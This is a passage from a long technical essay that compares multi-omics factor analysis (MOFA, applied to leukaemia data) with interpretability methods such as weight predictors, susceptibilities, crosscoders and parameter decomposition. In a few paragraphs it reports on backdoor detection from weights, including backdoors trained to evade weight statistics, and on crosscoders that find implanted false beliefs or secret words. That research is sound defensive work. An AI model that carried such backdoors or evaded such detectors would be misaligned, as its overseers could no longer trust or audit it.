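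Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in real data with known matches. One dataset had RNA and methylation measurements from each of 177 human cells, taken while a laboratory was turning skin cells into stem cells. All five methods they tried produced alignments with one of the two paths reversed, so stem cells ended up at both ends. Success on one dataset also doesn't guarantee success on another. A method called UnionCom failed under every setting on a mixture of four human cell lines, but succeeded under every setting on cells from mouse embryos.

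Because these alignments look fine, a biologist has no warning that they may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program, SONATA, that matches a dataset with slightly altered copies of itself. If cells that are far apart are repeatedly matched with each other, the dataset contains regions that a diagonal method could confuse. SONATA then lists the alternative alignments. The best of these were more accurate than the original alignments, but Zhou and colleagues could identify them only because they knew the true matches. In ordinary use the true matches are unknown, so someone has to supply outside evidence to choose among the alternatives.

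Xu and McCord recommend using whatever links between the datasets are available, such as a few variables that both contain or some cells with both measurements. Given a set of shared cells, the method Pamona matched the cell types correctly in four of the five scenarios. A method can still misplace a cell type that is absent from the shared set.

### Multi-Omics Factor Analysis

*Multi-Omics Factor Analysis*, or MOFA, is a method for vertical integration. It looks for *factors*, hidden variables inferred from data that account for variation in one or more evidence layers. It is unsupervised, which means that nobody tells it what outcome to predict. For each evidence layer m, the model is

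Y⁽ᵐ⁾ = Z W⁽ᵐ⁾ᵀ + noise⁽ᵐ⁾

Y⁽ᵐ⁾ is the table of measurements, with a row for each patient and a column for each variable. Z has a row for each patient and a column for each factor. W⁽ᵐ⁾ contains the *loadings*, which measure how strongly each variable follows each factor. The T means that the rows and columns of W⁽ᵐ⁾ are swapped so that it can be multiplied by Z. (Loadings are often called weights, but they aren't the weights of a neural network.) To predict one measurement, MOFA multiplies the patient's value for each factor by the variable's loading on that factor and adds the results.

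Each evidence layer has its own loadings and noise, but a single set of factor values, Z, links the layers, because a patient has the same value of each factor for RNA as for protein.

Here is an example with four patients, one factor, one RNA and two proteins. Each variable has an average of zero.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Loading | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
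| Factor (Z) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | | |
| RNA A | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 100% |
| Protein B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Protein C | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0% |

RNA A is always twice the factor, so its loading is 2 and the factor explains it completely. For protein B, the best-fitting loading is the sum of the products of factor and protein, divided by the sum of the factor's squares: (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The predicted values are then 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Each is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. The squares of the actual values add up to 2. The share of variance explained is

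R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared deviations from the average)

which is 1 − 1/2, or half. For a whole evidence layer, MOFA adds up the squares over all of its variables before dividing. The two proteins have total squared errors of 1 + 4 = 5 and total squared deviations of 2 + 4 = 6, so the factor explains 1/6, or about 17%, of the variation in protein, compared with 100% of the variation in RNA. These percentages show whether a factor is common to several evidence layers or belongs mainly to one.

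With real data, Z is unknown, so MOFA estimates it together with the loadings. The sign of a factor is arbitrary, because flipping the sign of all its values and loadings leaves every prediction the same. The estimates can also depend on where the calculation starts. For the leukaemia data, Argelaguet and colleagues ran MOFA from 25 random starting points and kept the model that fitted best.

MOFA favours *sparse* solutions, in which many loadings are zero. It can switch off a factor for an entire evidence layer, or set the loadings of individual variables within a layer to zero. The example above leaves out this pressure towards zero, which would make the loadings slightly smaller. A factor that involves 20 genes is easier to interpret than one that involves all 5,000. The user sets a minimum share of variance, and MOFA drops any factor that explains less than that in every evidence layer.

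A sparse autoencoder's formula resembles MOFA's, with feature strengths in place of factor values and directions in place of loadings. But the autoencoder keeps most strengths at zero for any one input, whereas MOFA keeps many loadings at zero and gives every patient a value for every factor.

Missing data is less of a problem than in early integration, because MOFA can estimate a patient's factor values from whichever measurements exist. If a fifth patient had no RNA data but MOFA estimated the factor at 0.5 from the protein data, it would predict 2 × 0.5 = 1 for RNA A. MOFA can also use different noise models for different layers, so it can combine yes-or-no data such as mutations with counts and continuous measurements.

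The model is linear, so it can miss nonlinear relationships. Suppose three patients have factor values of −1, 0 and 1, and a protein is equally high in the first and third but low in the second. The factor determines the protein's level exactly, but the best-fitting loading is zero because the rise on one side cancels the rise on the other.

Reviews disagree about how to classify MOFA. Hemme and colleagues list its successor, MOFA+, under early integration. *Unsupervised Multi-Omics Data Integration Methods* (Vahabi and Michailidis, 2022) groups MOFA with methods that join all the data into one table. But MOFA seems closer to intermediate integration, because it has separate loadings and noise for each evidence layer and a set of hidden variables shared across layers.

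### The leukaemia study

Argelaguet and colleagues applied MOFA to data from 200 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the immune system's B cells. The data covered mutations, RNA, methylation and drug responses. An earlier study had obtained the drug responses by exposing the patients' cells to drugs in the laboratory and measuring how many survived. Nearly 40% of the patients lacked at least one of the four kinds of data.

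MOFA found ten factors, each of which explained at least 2% of the variation in some evidence layer.

| Evidence layer | Variation explained by all ten factors |
|---|---|
| Drug response | 41% |
| RNA | 38% |
| Methylation | 24% |
| Mutations | 24% |

More than half of the variation in each evidence layer therefore remained unexplained. Some of it is presumably measurement noise, and some may be specific to individual patients or too non-linear for the model to capture.

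Factors 1 and 2 were active in most of the evidence layers and matched two of the most important clinical markers for this disease. Factor 1 corresponded to the mutation status of IGHV, a gene region that B cells use to make antibodies, and Factor 2 corresponded to whether the cancer cells had an extra copy of chromosome 12. Both markers were already among the 69 mutations in the data, but MOFA linked them to broad differences in the other evidence layers without any information about which mutations mattered.

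The disagreements with the clinical records are better evidence that the factors pick up something real. Factor 1 matched the recorded IGHV status of 176 patients, suggested a status for 12 who had none on record, and contradicted the record for the remaining 12. Nine of these last 12 had intermediate molecular profiles, so a yes-or-no label may not describe them well. The other three clearly didn't fit their label. Argelaguet and colleagues checked them against data that MOFA had not used, a further drug test and more detailed DNA sequencing, and both confirmed that the three were unusual for their group.

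The two well-known markers accounted for less than a fifth of the variance that MOFA explained. Argelaguet and colleagues concluded that Factor 5, which was active in RNA and drug response, reflected oxidative stress, the harm that reactive oxygen molecules do to cells. This process had received little attention in this leukaemia. The genes with the largest loadings make heat-shock proteins, which help a cell fold its other proteins under stress. The drugs with the largest loadings included some that act on reactive oxygen molecules or on the cell's response to DNA damage. The interpretation has more support than either layer would give it alone, because the RNA and drug-response data are separate evidence for it.

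The researchers also refitted the model with one evidence layer left out at a time to see how much each kind of data contributed. They could still recover the factors that were active in several layers, but some of the others depended on one particular layer. Together, the ten factors predicted how soon patients would need their next treatment about as well as the clinical measures doctors already use.

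### What a factor does not show about cause

MOFA's calculation shows only that certain measurements vary together. It doesn't show that the factors produce the measurements, although the equation makes it look that way by putting the factors on one side and the measurements on the other. In the four-patient example, MOFA would give the same result whether RNA A raised protein B, protein B raised RNA A, or something else raised both.

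Some of the leukaemia factors probably have little to do with how the cancer works. Factor 4 explained 9% of the variation in RNA and involved genes of the immune system's T cells, probably because some samples contained T cells and other cells besides the leukaemia cells. In a second study, of 87 mouse stem cells, one of the three factors tracked a known measure of cell quality. A factor that reflects poor quality can appear in several evidence layers if the same poor sample was used for all of them, so agreement between layers doesn't rule out a technical cause.

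A factor can predict an outcome without causing it. Factors 7 and 8 were associated with the time to the next treatment, but also with whether patients had received chemo-immunotherapy before the sample was taken. The earlier treatment may have changed the cells, or patients with more aggressive disease may have been more likely to receive that treatment. In either case, the factors could help predict the time to the next treatment without being good drug targets.

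Vahabi and Michailidis describe identifying causal relationships in multi-omics as "still very much a work in progress." For Factor 5, oxidative stress may change how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, or some other difference between patients may affect both the stress and the response. The experiments tested drugs on every patient's cells but did not manipulate oxidative stress. To find out whether stress changes the drug response, biologists would have to raise or lower it in cells from the same patient and test the drugs again.

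## Why the same statistics do not fit a single network, and what can replace them

MOFA learns its factors from differences between samples. A gene with the same RNA level in every leukaemia patient could not help explain why the patients differed. Every weight in a single network is like that gene. If a researcher runs four prompts (input texts) through a language model and records one weight and one activation each time, only the activation can vary.

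| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Activation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Weight minus its average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation minus its average | −2 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Factor models work with each variable's deviations from its average. A single network's weights are the same for every prompt, so their deviations are all zero. Each weight's best-fitting loading is therefore zero whatever values the factor takes, and no weight can share a factor with an activation. More prompts would only add more zeros.

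The weight may still matter a great deal. The activation could be the weight times a signal that takes the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.2 across the prompts. Doubling the weight would then double the activation on every prompt, but you can't learn this from a table that contains only one value of the weight.

### When the prompt explains everything

A researcher could leave out the weights and fit a factor model to the activations and outputs alone. Both vary, but both depend on the prompt. Suppose neuron A controls the language of a model's answer, while neuron B responds to accented letters and nothing later in the network uses its output.

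| | French prompt 1 | French prompt 2 | English prompt 1 | English prompt 2 | French prompt asking for an English answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Answer in French (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first four prompts, a single factor with the values 1, 1, −1 and −1 explains all the variation in both neurons and in the answer. It would look like a mechanism for choosing a language that involves B as much as A. If the French prompts were also about cooking, the same factor could equally represent cooking.

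The fifth prompt separates the neurons, because A follows the language of the answer and B the language of the prompt. This doesn't prove that A controls the language of the answer, and the researcher had to think of the alternative explanation before writing a prompt to test it. But researchers can ask the model every question in both languages, whereas biologists can't observe the same patient with and without an inherited mutation.

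### Comparing many models

The weights do vary if each row of the table is a different network. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers on four collections of pictures. The networks had 4,970 weights each and differed in training settings such as the learning rate. For each collection, the researchers used 15,000 networks to fit a model that predicts a network's accuracy on new pictures from its weights alone, then tested it on the other 15,000. These are the results for one collection, a set of small photographs:

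| What the predictor used | Number of variables | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 4,970 | 0.970 |
| Averages, variances and percentiles for each network layer | 56 | 0.984 |
| The same statistics for the whole network | 7 | 0.914 |
| Training settings | 7 | 0.934 |

The 56 statistics contain no information that the weights lack, but they gave better predictions. One likely reason, which Unterthiner and colleagues suggest, is that a model with fewer variables needs fewer samples. Averages and percentiles also have the advantage that they don't depend on the order of the weights. A gene is the same gene in every patient, but the 17th weight in one network need not do the same job as the 17th weight in another, because consistently reordering a network's internal units changes the positions of the weights without changing any output.

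These scores came from a model built from decision trees. A nearly linear model reached only 0.727 with the same 56 statistics, so a linear method like MOFA would probably have missed much of the relationship. The scores may also be high partly because many of the networks had learned almost nothing and were easy to tell apart from the rest. Among the networks trained with two of the optimisers, one threshold on the final layer's weights separated the failures from the successes perfectly. When the researchers applied a predictor to 216 much larger networks, its ranking correlated with the ranking by test accuracy at only 0.28 to 0.59.

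Accuracy is also a very coarse description of a network. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about another network's weights, such as whether that network has dead neurons. The training set was about 4,400 toy transformers with about 2,000 weights each, and the researchers had deliberately given many of these transformers harmless defects. The test set had 50 normal models and 50 with a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular trigger. No model in the training set had a backdoor.

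The oracle's answers add up to a suspicion score. A randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first figure (the AUROC) fell to 81% on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor. Kabra and colleagues compared the oracle with a hand-designed statistic for detecting the most common kind.

| Kind of backdoor | Oracle | Hand-designed statistic |
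|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Trained to evade weight statistics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Very weak | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The oracle has the advantage of never failing completely, but it is still far from usable as an alarm. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the normal models. If 10 models in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 normal ones. It is also unclear how to feed the weights of a model a million times larger into a language model.

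Both studies predict a property of a network from its weights without using its activations. For a fuller integration, researchers could run every model in the collection on the same inputs and add columns for activations and outputs. Every type of evidence would then vary between samples, as in a multi-omics study.

Comparing *checkpoints*, copies of one model saved during training, is cheaper than training many large models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Its 144 components are 128 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and 16 blocks that process each position separately. For each component, the researchers measured how sharply the model's predictions of closing brackets changed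 when they shifted the component's weights slightly, and how much those predictions changed when they ablated the component.

The two measures tended to rise and fall together from one checkpoint to the next, with a median correlation of 0.51 after adjustment for training step and overall performance. But when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation effect with the median effect over all components, the correlation was still 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. Some agreement was specific to the component in 82% of cases, but much less than one would infer from the first correlation alone.

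### Shifting the data and the weights

A single trained model can also supply variation if researchers disturb it. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a certain kind of text. They work at the research organisation Timaeus and call this response a *susceptibility*. Retraining the model for every kind of text would take too long, but a result from statistical physics allows them to estimate the response from many slightly altered copies of the trained model. A sampling program generates the copies by adding noise to the weights, while favouring copies that stay close to the original and still predict text well. For an attention head and a token in a particular context, the susceptibility is

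χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here L is the average *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and ℓ is the loss on the chosen token. φ is the rise in L when only that head's weights change. Suppose three altered copies of the head raise L by 1, 2 and 3 units.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in average loss (φ) | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| ℓ − L for token 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2/3 |
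| ℓ − L for token 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +2/3 |

Damaging the head hurts the prediction of token 1 more than it hurts the average prediction, so the head probably helps to predict that token. The damage hurts the prediction of token 2 less than average, so the head probably makes that token harder to predict.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a small transformer with 3 million weights, using 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections. This gave them a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They applied principal component analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables behind a single table.

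The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first network layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for all the heads and mostly separated the ends of words from their beginnings, so it reflected the kind of token much more than differences in what the heads do. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the other heads from the *induction circuit*, a group of heads known from earlier work to detect a repeated sequence and continue it. The same separation appeared in four independently trained models. The leukaemia study's 2% threshold for keeping a factor would have excluded the second component.

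A follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), removed the common component before looking for groups of similar tokens. Among 780,000 tokens, it found 510 groups, such as exponents in mathematical code and the full stops in abbreviations like "U.S." Half the groups matched features from sparse autoencoders, but this is only moderate support because the autoencoders came from a larger model in the same family.

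If susceptibilities measure a response to training data, they should predict what happens when the data changes. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this by retraining the small transformer with different weights on the tokens that the second component had linked to the induction circuit. When these tokens had no weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With four times the normal weight, the heads formed earlier, and models often had three instead of one or two.

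Wang and Murfet also tried to control which of two algorithms a model learns. They trained small transformers to judge whether brackets are correctly nested, but the training data omitted strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting. On the omitted strings, 100 models averaged 31% accuracy. The researchers then added training examples that, according to the susceptibilities, would favour counting, and the average over 100 new models fell to 0.4%. Examples meant to favour nesting raised the average from 31% to 50%, but further measurements showed that they had made nesting easier to learn, whereas the theory had predicted that they would make counting harder.

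These experiments used very small models, and the sampling may be less reliable in larger ones. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampling procedure moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the copies no longer represented the model under study. Settings strict enough to preserve the predictions produced copies that reflected only the added noise. Baker and colleagues also say sampling quality is their method's main limitation.

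Another way to get variation is to record how much each weight contributes on each input. In the example at the start of this section, the weight is always 5, but its product with the incoming signal is 1, 3, 2 and 6. For a single weight this adds no information, because the product is the signal multiplied by a constant. It is more useful if researchers first split the weight matrices into meaningful pieces, as parameter decomposition tries to do, and then record which pieces the network needs for each input.

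### Joint models of activations

Activations vary from input to input, and researchers can run the same inputs through two networks, so they know exactly which rows belong together. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups compared networks with *canonical correlation analysis*. Given two tables of activations, X and Y, it looks for the weighted sums u and v of their columns that maximise

correlation(Xu, Yv)

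Suppose two neurons in one network have the values (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) on four inputs, and a neuron in another network has the values (2, 0, 0, −2). The third neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of the first two, but a correlation of 1 with their sum. Canonical correlation analysis would find this match, which a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss.

It can also find meaningless matches. With 1,000 neurons and 500 inputs, some weighted sum of the neurons can usually reproduce any pattern over the inputs, so even unrelated networks appear to match perfectly. Biologists have the same problem when they have more genes than patients, but with a network we can simply run more inputs. A more lasting drawback is that comparisons of whole representations often produce only an overall measure of similarity, as Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) note in *Sparse Crosscoders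 for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. That measure doesn't identify what the networks have in common.

Lindsey and colleagues proposed the *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several network layers or several models. For activations a₁, a₂ and so on from the different sources, it calculates

f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + b)

aₛ ≈ Dₛf + cₛ for each source s

The list f contains the strength of each feature on the current input. Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. A crosscoder is closer to MOFA than an ordinary sparse autoencoder is, because its sources share f but each has its own directions, Dₛ, just as each evidence layer in MOFA has its own loadings.

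In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reconstructed activations better than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, though it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same quality. A feature could persist through many network layers while its direction changed considerably. Finding the same feature in several network layers is less informative than finding agreement between RNA and protein, because each network layer receives the output of earlier ones and passes much of it on.

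Some of the overlap may also not be real. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders mostly learn features tied to particular network layers. On average, only one or two network layers drive a feature's strength, even when the sizes of its directions make it appear to span the whole model. A modified crosscoder that hides random network layers during training cut reconstruction error by 25 to 50% on four models.

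Researchers also use crosscoders to find what further training changed in a model. A feature looks new if its direction is sizeable in the new version and zero in the old one. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most were artefacts.

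One cause is the penalty that keeps features sparse. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the crosscoder chooses a size d for each by minimising

(strength − d)² + 0.3d

The best size for the chat model is 0.85. For the base model, the formula gives −0.05, but a size can't be negative, so the crosscoder sets it to zero. The concept then looks new, although the base model already had it. A concept can also look new when the crosscoder uses separate features for the two models, because two features of size 1 incur the same penalty as one shared feature of size 1 in each model. Minder and colleagues found that both problems nearly disappeared when they dropped the penalty and kept only a fixed number of the strongest features.

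Crosscoders also tend to miss features that only one model has, because their training favors features that help to reconstruct both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In a test with artificial data, where they knew the right answer, this version recovered more of the features unique to one model but also produced more false positives. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in Qwen linked to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening it changed how much the model censored its answers.

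Small changes are particularly easy to miss. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained a crosscoder to reconstruct both the activations of two models and the difference between them. They tested it on ten models with known alterations, such as false beliefs or a secret word, and found features that changed the relevant behaviour when strengthened or weakened. The method did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only about as well as an existing method that examines the activation differences without a dictionary.

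Other crosscoders cover a series of checkpoints, as in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), which tracks when features appear during training. All of these methods jointly model several sets of activations and leave out the weights. In biology, this would be like combining RNA measurements from several tissues.

### Many inputs, few models

The right design depends on the question.

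| Question | One row is | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which activations accompany a certain output? | An input | The topic or language of the prompt explains both |
| Which properties of the weights go with a certain behaviour? | An independently trained model | Too few models, and no fixed match between their weights |
| What develops together during training? | A checkpoint | Everything changes with training time |
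| What kind of data does a component depend on? | A token, with responses estimated from altered copies | The copies no longer behave like the original |
| Which weights does the network need for an input? | An input | The contributions partly repeat the activations |
| What do two models or network layers share? | An input that goes through both | The dictionary creates or hides differences |

The leukaemia study had about 48 variables for every patient. A researcher with one language model can easily run a million prompts, so chance patterns among the activations are a much smaller problem. But for questions about how training shapes models, each model is one sample, and those million prompts are like a million measurements of one patient. A researcher with 100 models of a billion weights each would have 10 million variables per sample.

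Suppose models trained in the same way differ in how often they refuse a certain kind of request, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A researcher wants the average refusal rate for this kind of training, and tests m models on n prompts each. If the rate is near 50%, single answers have a standard deviation of about 50 points, and

standard error = √(10²/m + 50²/(mn))

With 4 models and 100 prompts each, the standard error is 5.6 points. Using 10,000 prompts per model reduces it only to 5.0, because the differences between the four models remain. Using 16 models with 100 prompts each would reduce it to 2.8 points and require 1,600 answers instead of 40,000.

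## Splitting weights into parts that can be tied to activations and outputs

A network may need only some of its weights for any particular prompt, and researchers use *parameter decomposition* to try to identify them. They split each weight matrix into simpler pieces that add up to the original, then estimate which pieces the network needs for each token. Which pieces it needs depends on the activations, and researchers check their estimates by removing pieces and comparing outputs. MOFA links evidence layers through correlations across samples, whereas parameter decomposition links weights, activations and outputs through the network's own computations.

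In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a team led from the interpretability company Goodfire split the weights of an entire small language model into such parts. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It has two predecessors from 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition introduced the idea of splitting a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original, with only a few pieces needed for each input. Stochastic parameter decomposition made the pieces much smaller and tested them by removing random amounts of those that seemed unnecessary.

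### From a matrix to its pieces

VPD's pieces, called *subcomponents*, are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. Each has a list of numbers v for reading and another list u for writing. It multiplies the incoming activations by v, number by number, adds the products to get a single number, and outputs that number times u. The full weight matrix is

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. Training pushes this remainder towards zero.

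One way to split the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (2, 2) exactly is u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, where u₁ = (1, 2), v₁ = (1, 1), u₂ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, −1).

| Input | Piece 1 reads | Piece 1 writes | Piece 2 reads | Piece 2 writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 4) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 4) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The matrix is the same in both rows, but the first input needs only piece 1 and the second needs only piece 2. You can't see this from the individual weights. For example, the 0 in the matrix is the sum of a 1 from one piece and a −1 from the other. VPD allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so that it can separate computations on features in superposition.

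### Estimating which pieces matter

A subcomponent that reads zero has no effect, but one that reads a large number may not matter either, because later steps can cancel what it writes or leave it unused. VPD therefore trains a second network to estimate the *causal importance*, g, of every subcomponent at every token. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the model's output, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged.

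The second network estimates importances from activations throughout the model under study. In the published experiment, it was a transformer whose stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. Like sparse autoencoder features, the importances are estimates from a fitted model, so they need checking.

VPD checks them by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask,

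m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.4, any value from 0.4 to 1. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0, so the output must not depend on it.

The model then runs with the masked weights, and VPD compares its next-token probabilities, q, with the original model's, p. The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, summed over all possible tokens:

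D = Σ p ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the original and masked models give identical probabilities. If the original model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the masked model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19.

VPD picks r both at random and adversarially. In the adversarial case, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts r to increase the divergence, searching for the most damaging masks that the importances permit. Training changes the subcomponents and the importance network to keep the divergence small in both cases.

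VPD also penalises the sum of the importances, because setting every importance to 1 would fully satisfy this requirement without explaining anything. Each importance is raised to a power before summing, and that power falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the penalty ends up close to a count of the subcomponents in use.

A further penalty is meant to keep each subcomponent simple. Even a rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs for different inputs, and the count gives no reason to split it. If a subcomponent matters fully for n tokens in a batch and not at all for the rest, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). For one subcomponent that matters for four tokens, this expression equals 4 log₂ 5, or 9.3. For two subcomponents that matter for two tokens each, the total is 2 × 2 log₂ 3, or 6.3, so training favours the split.

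### Why every permitted combination has to work

Suppose a model's output is 5, and two of its parts contribute +1 and −1 to it. Removing both leaves the output at 5, but removing only the −1 part raises it to 6, and removing only the +1 part lowers it to 4. Testing the parts only by removing them together would make both look unnecessary, although the network needs each to cancel the other. VPD's rule counts both parts as important.

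Random masks can detect this, but they understate it. If both parts are wrongly assigned an importance of 0, independent random masks shift the output by 1/3 on average, while an adversary shifts it by 1. The gap grows with the number of parts. With 100 such pairs, the random shifts mostly cancel and typically total about 4, but an adversary can shift the output by 100 by removing every −1 part.

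The rule also excludes decompositions that are unrelated to the network. One could invent a piece for each training text that gives the right output for that text, and mark it as the only important piece there. A final piece, never marked important, would make the pieces sum to the original weights. This decomposition would reproduce every output if the unimportant pieces were always fully off, but it fails when masks can turn them partly on, because the invented pieces interfere with each other. For the same reason, the rule discourages *feature splitting*, in which a method divides one general feature into many narrow ones.

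If the rule holds, explanations of single inputs can be combined, which is necessary for building an explanation of the whole model from them. A researcher who has found the pieces that matter for each of two sentences can keep both sets, and the model should still give nearly the same output for each sentence.

But Bushnaq and colleagues don't want the rule to hold without exception. A network with features in superposition has many idle circuits that each add a little noise. If 500 of them contribute +0.01 and 500 contribute −0.01, the total is zero, but an adversary who removes all the negative ones shifts the output by 5. It would be odd to call all 1,000 circuits important for that reason. So when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same r for every text in a batch, so it has to find systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise in one text. They say they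 don't know how much robustness is enough.

### Tests on a small language model

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million weights. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices (MLP blocks process each position separately) but not the matrices that convert between tokens and activations. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 ended up in use, and an average token needed 205 of these, or 2.1%.

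| What runs | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The losses look similar, but late in training even small improvements take a lot of computation. With only the supposedly important subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The researchers point out that the equivalent figure for GPT-4 was 10% when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced activations at only one layer, but they caution that the two models may not be comparable.

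Adversarial masks did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40.2 after 320 steps, compared with 67.2 when all of the weight matrices are deleted. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore very important, and the decomposition satisfies its central rule only against a weak adversary.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which are models trained to imitate a network component. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of active parts, the loss rose less with VPD, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per block or individual weights. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while standard transcoders train on the output of each block. When the researchers trained the methods with matching objectives, VPD no longer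 did better in every comparison, although its results depended less on the choice of training objective.

The researchers tested whether the subcomponents are interpretable by showing a language model several texts in which a given subcomponent mattered and one in which it didn't, then asking it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD did about as well as standard transcoders when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, but scored much lower when they included them.

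### Attention spread over several heads

Each attention head scores earlier tokens to decide how much information to take from them. The score compares a *query*, computed from the current token's activations, with a *key*, computed from the earlier token's. Since VPD writes both the query and key matrices as sums of pieces, the score becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

score = Σ (number the query piece reads) × (u_query · u_key) × (number the key piece reads)

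The middle term comes from the weights and measures how well the two pieces match. It differs between heads and changes with the distance between the tokens. The other two terms depend on the activations. The equation shows exactly how evidence from weights and activations combines, which no factor model of RNA and protein can do.

In the second network layer, one query piece is important for 96.7% of tokens and one key piece for 99.8%. In several heads, the two match strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Interpretability researchers would usually attribute attention to the previous token to a single "previous token head", and this layer has an obvious candidate, but the drop was not limited to that head. Ablating other query pieces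 made no visible difference.

Another query piece activates strongly on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. In "she is", it also activates strongly, but removing it rarely matters because its weights match it to two key pieces that respond to "it" and "there", not to "she". Its activation alone would suggest that it matters as much in "she is" as in "it is". Together, the query and key pieces form a crude detector that sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

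### Following a prediction through the model

To trace a whole prediction, the researchers draw an *attribution graph*, whose lines show how much one subcomponent influences another. They estimate each influence by multiplying together the earlier subcomponent's activation, its importance, and the rate at which a small change in it would directly change the later one.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the subcomponents needed for this one prediction, first without an adversary and then with one.

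| Masks | Graph found without an adversary (6 subcomponents) | Graph found with one (150 subcomponents) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest permitted values | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | less than 0.0005 | 0.443 |

*(Probability of "her")*

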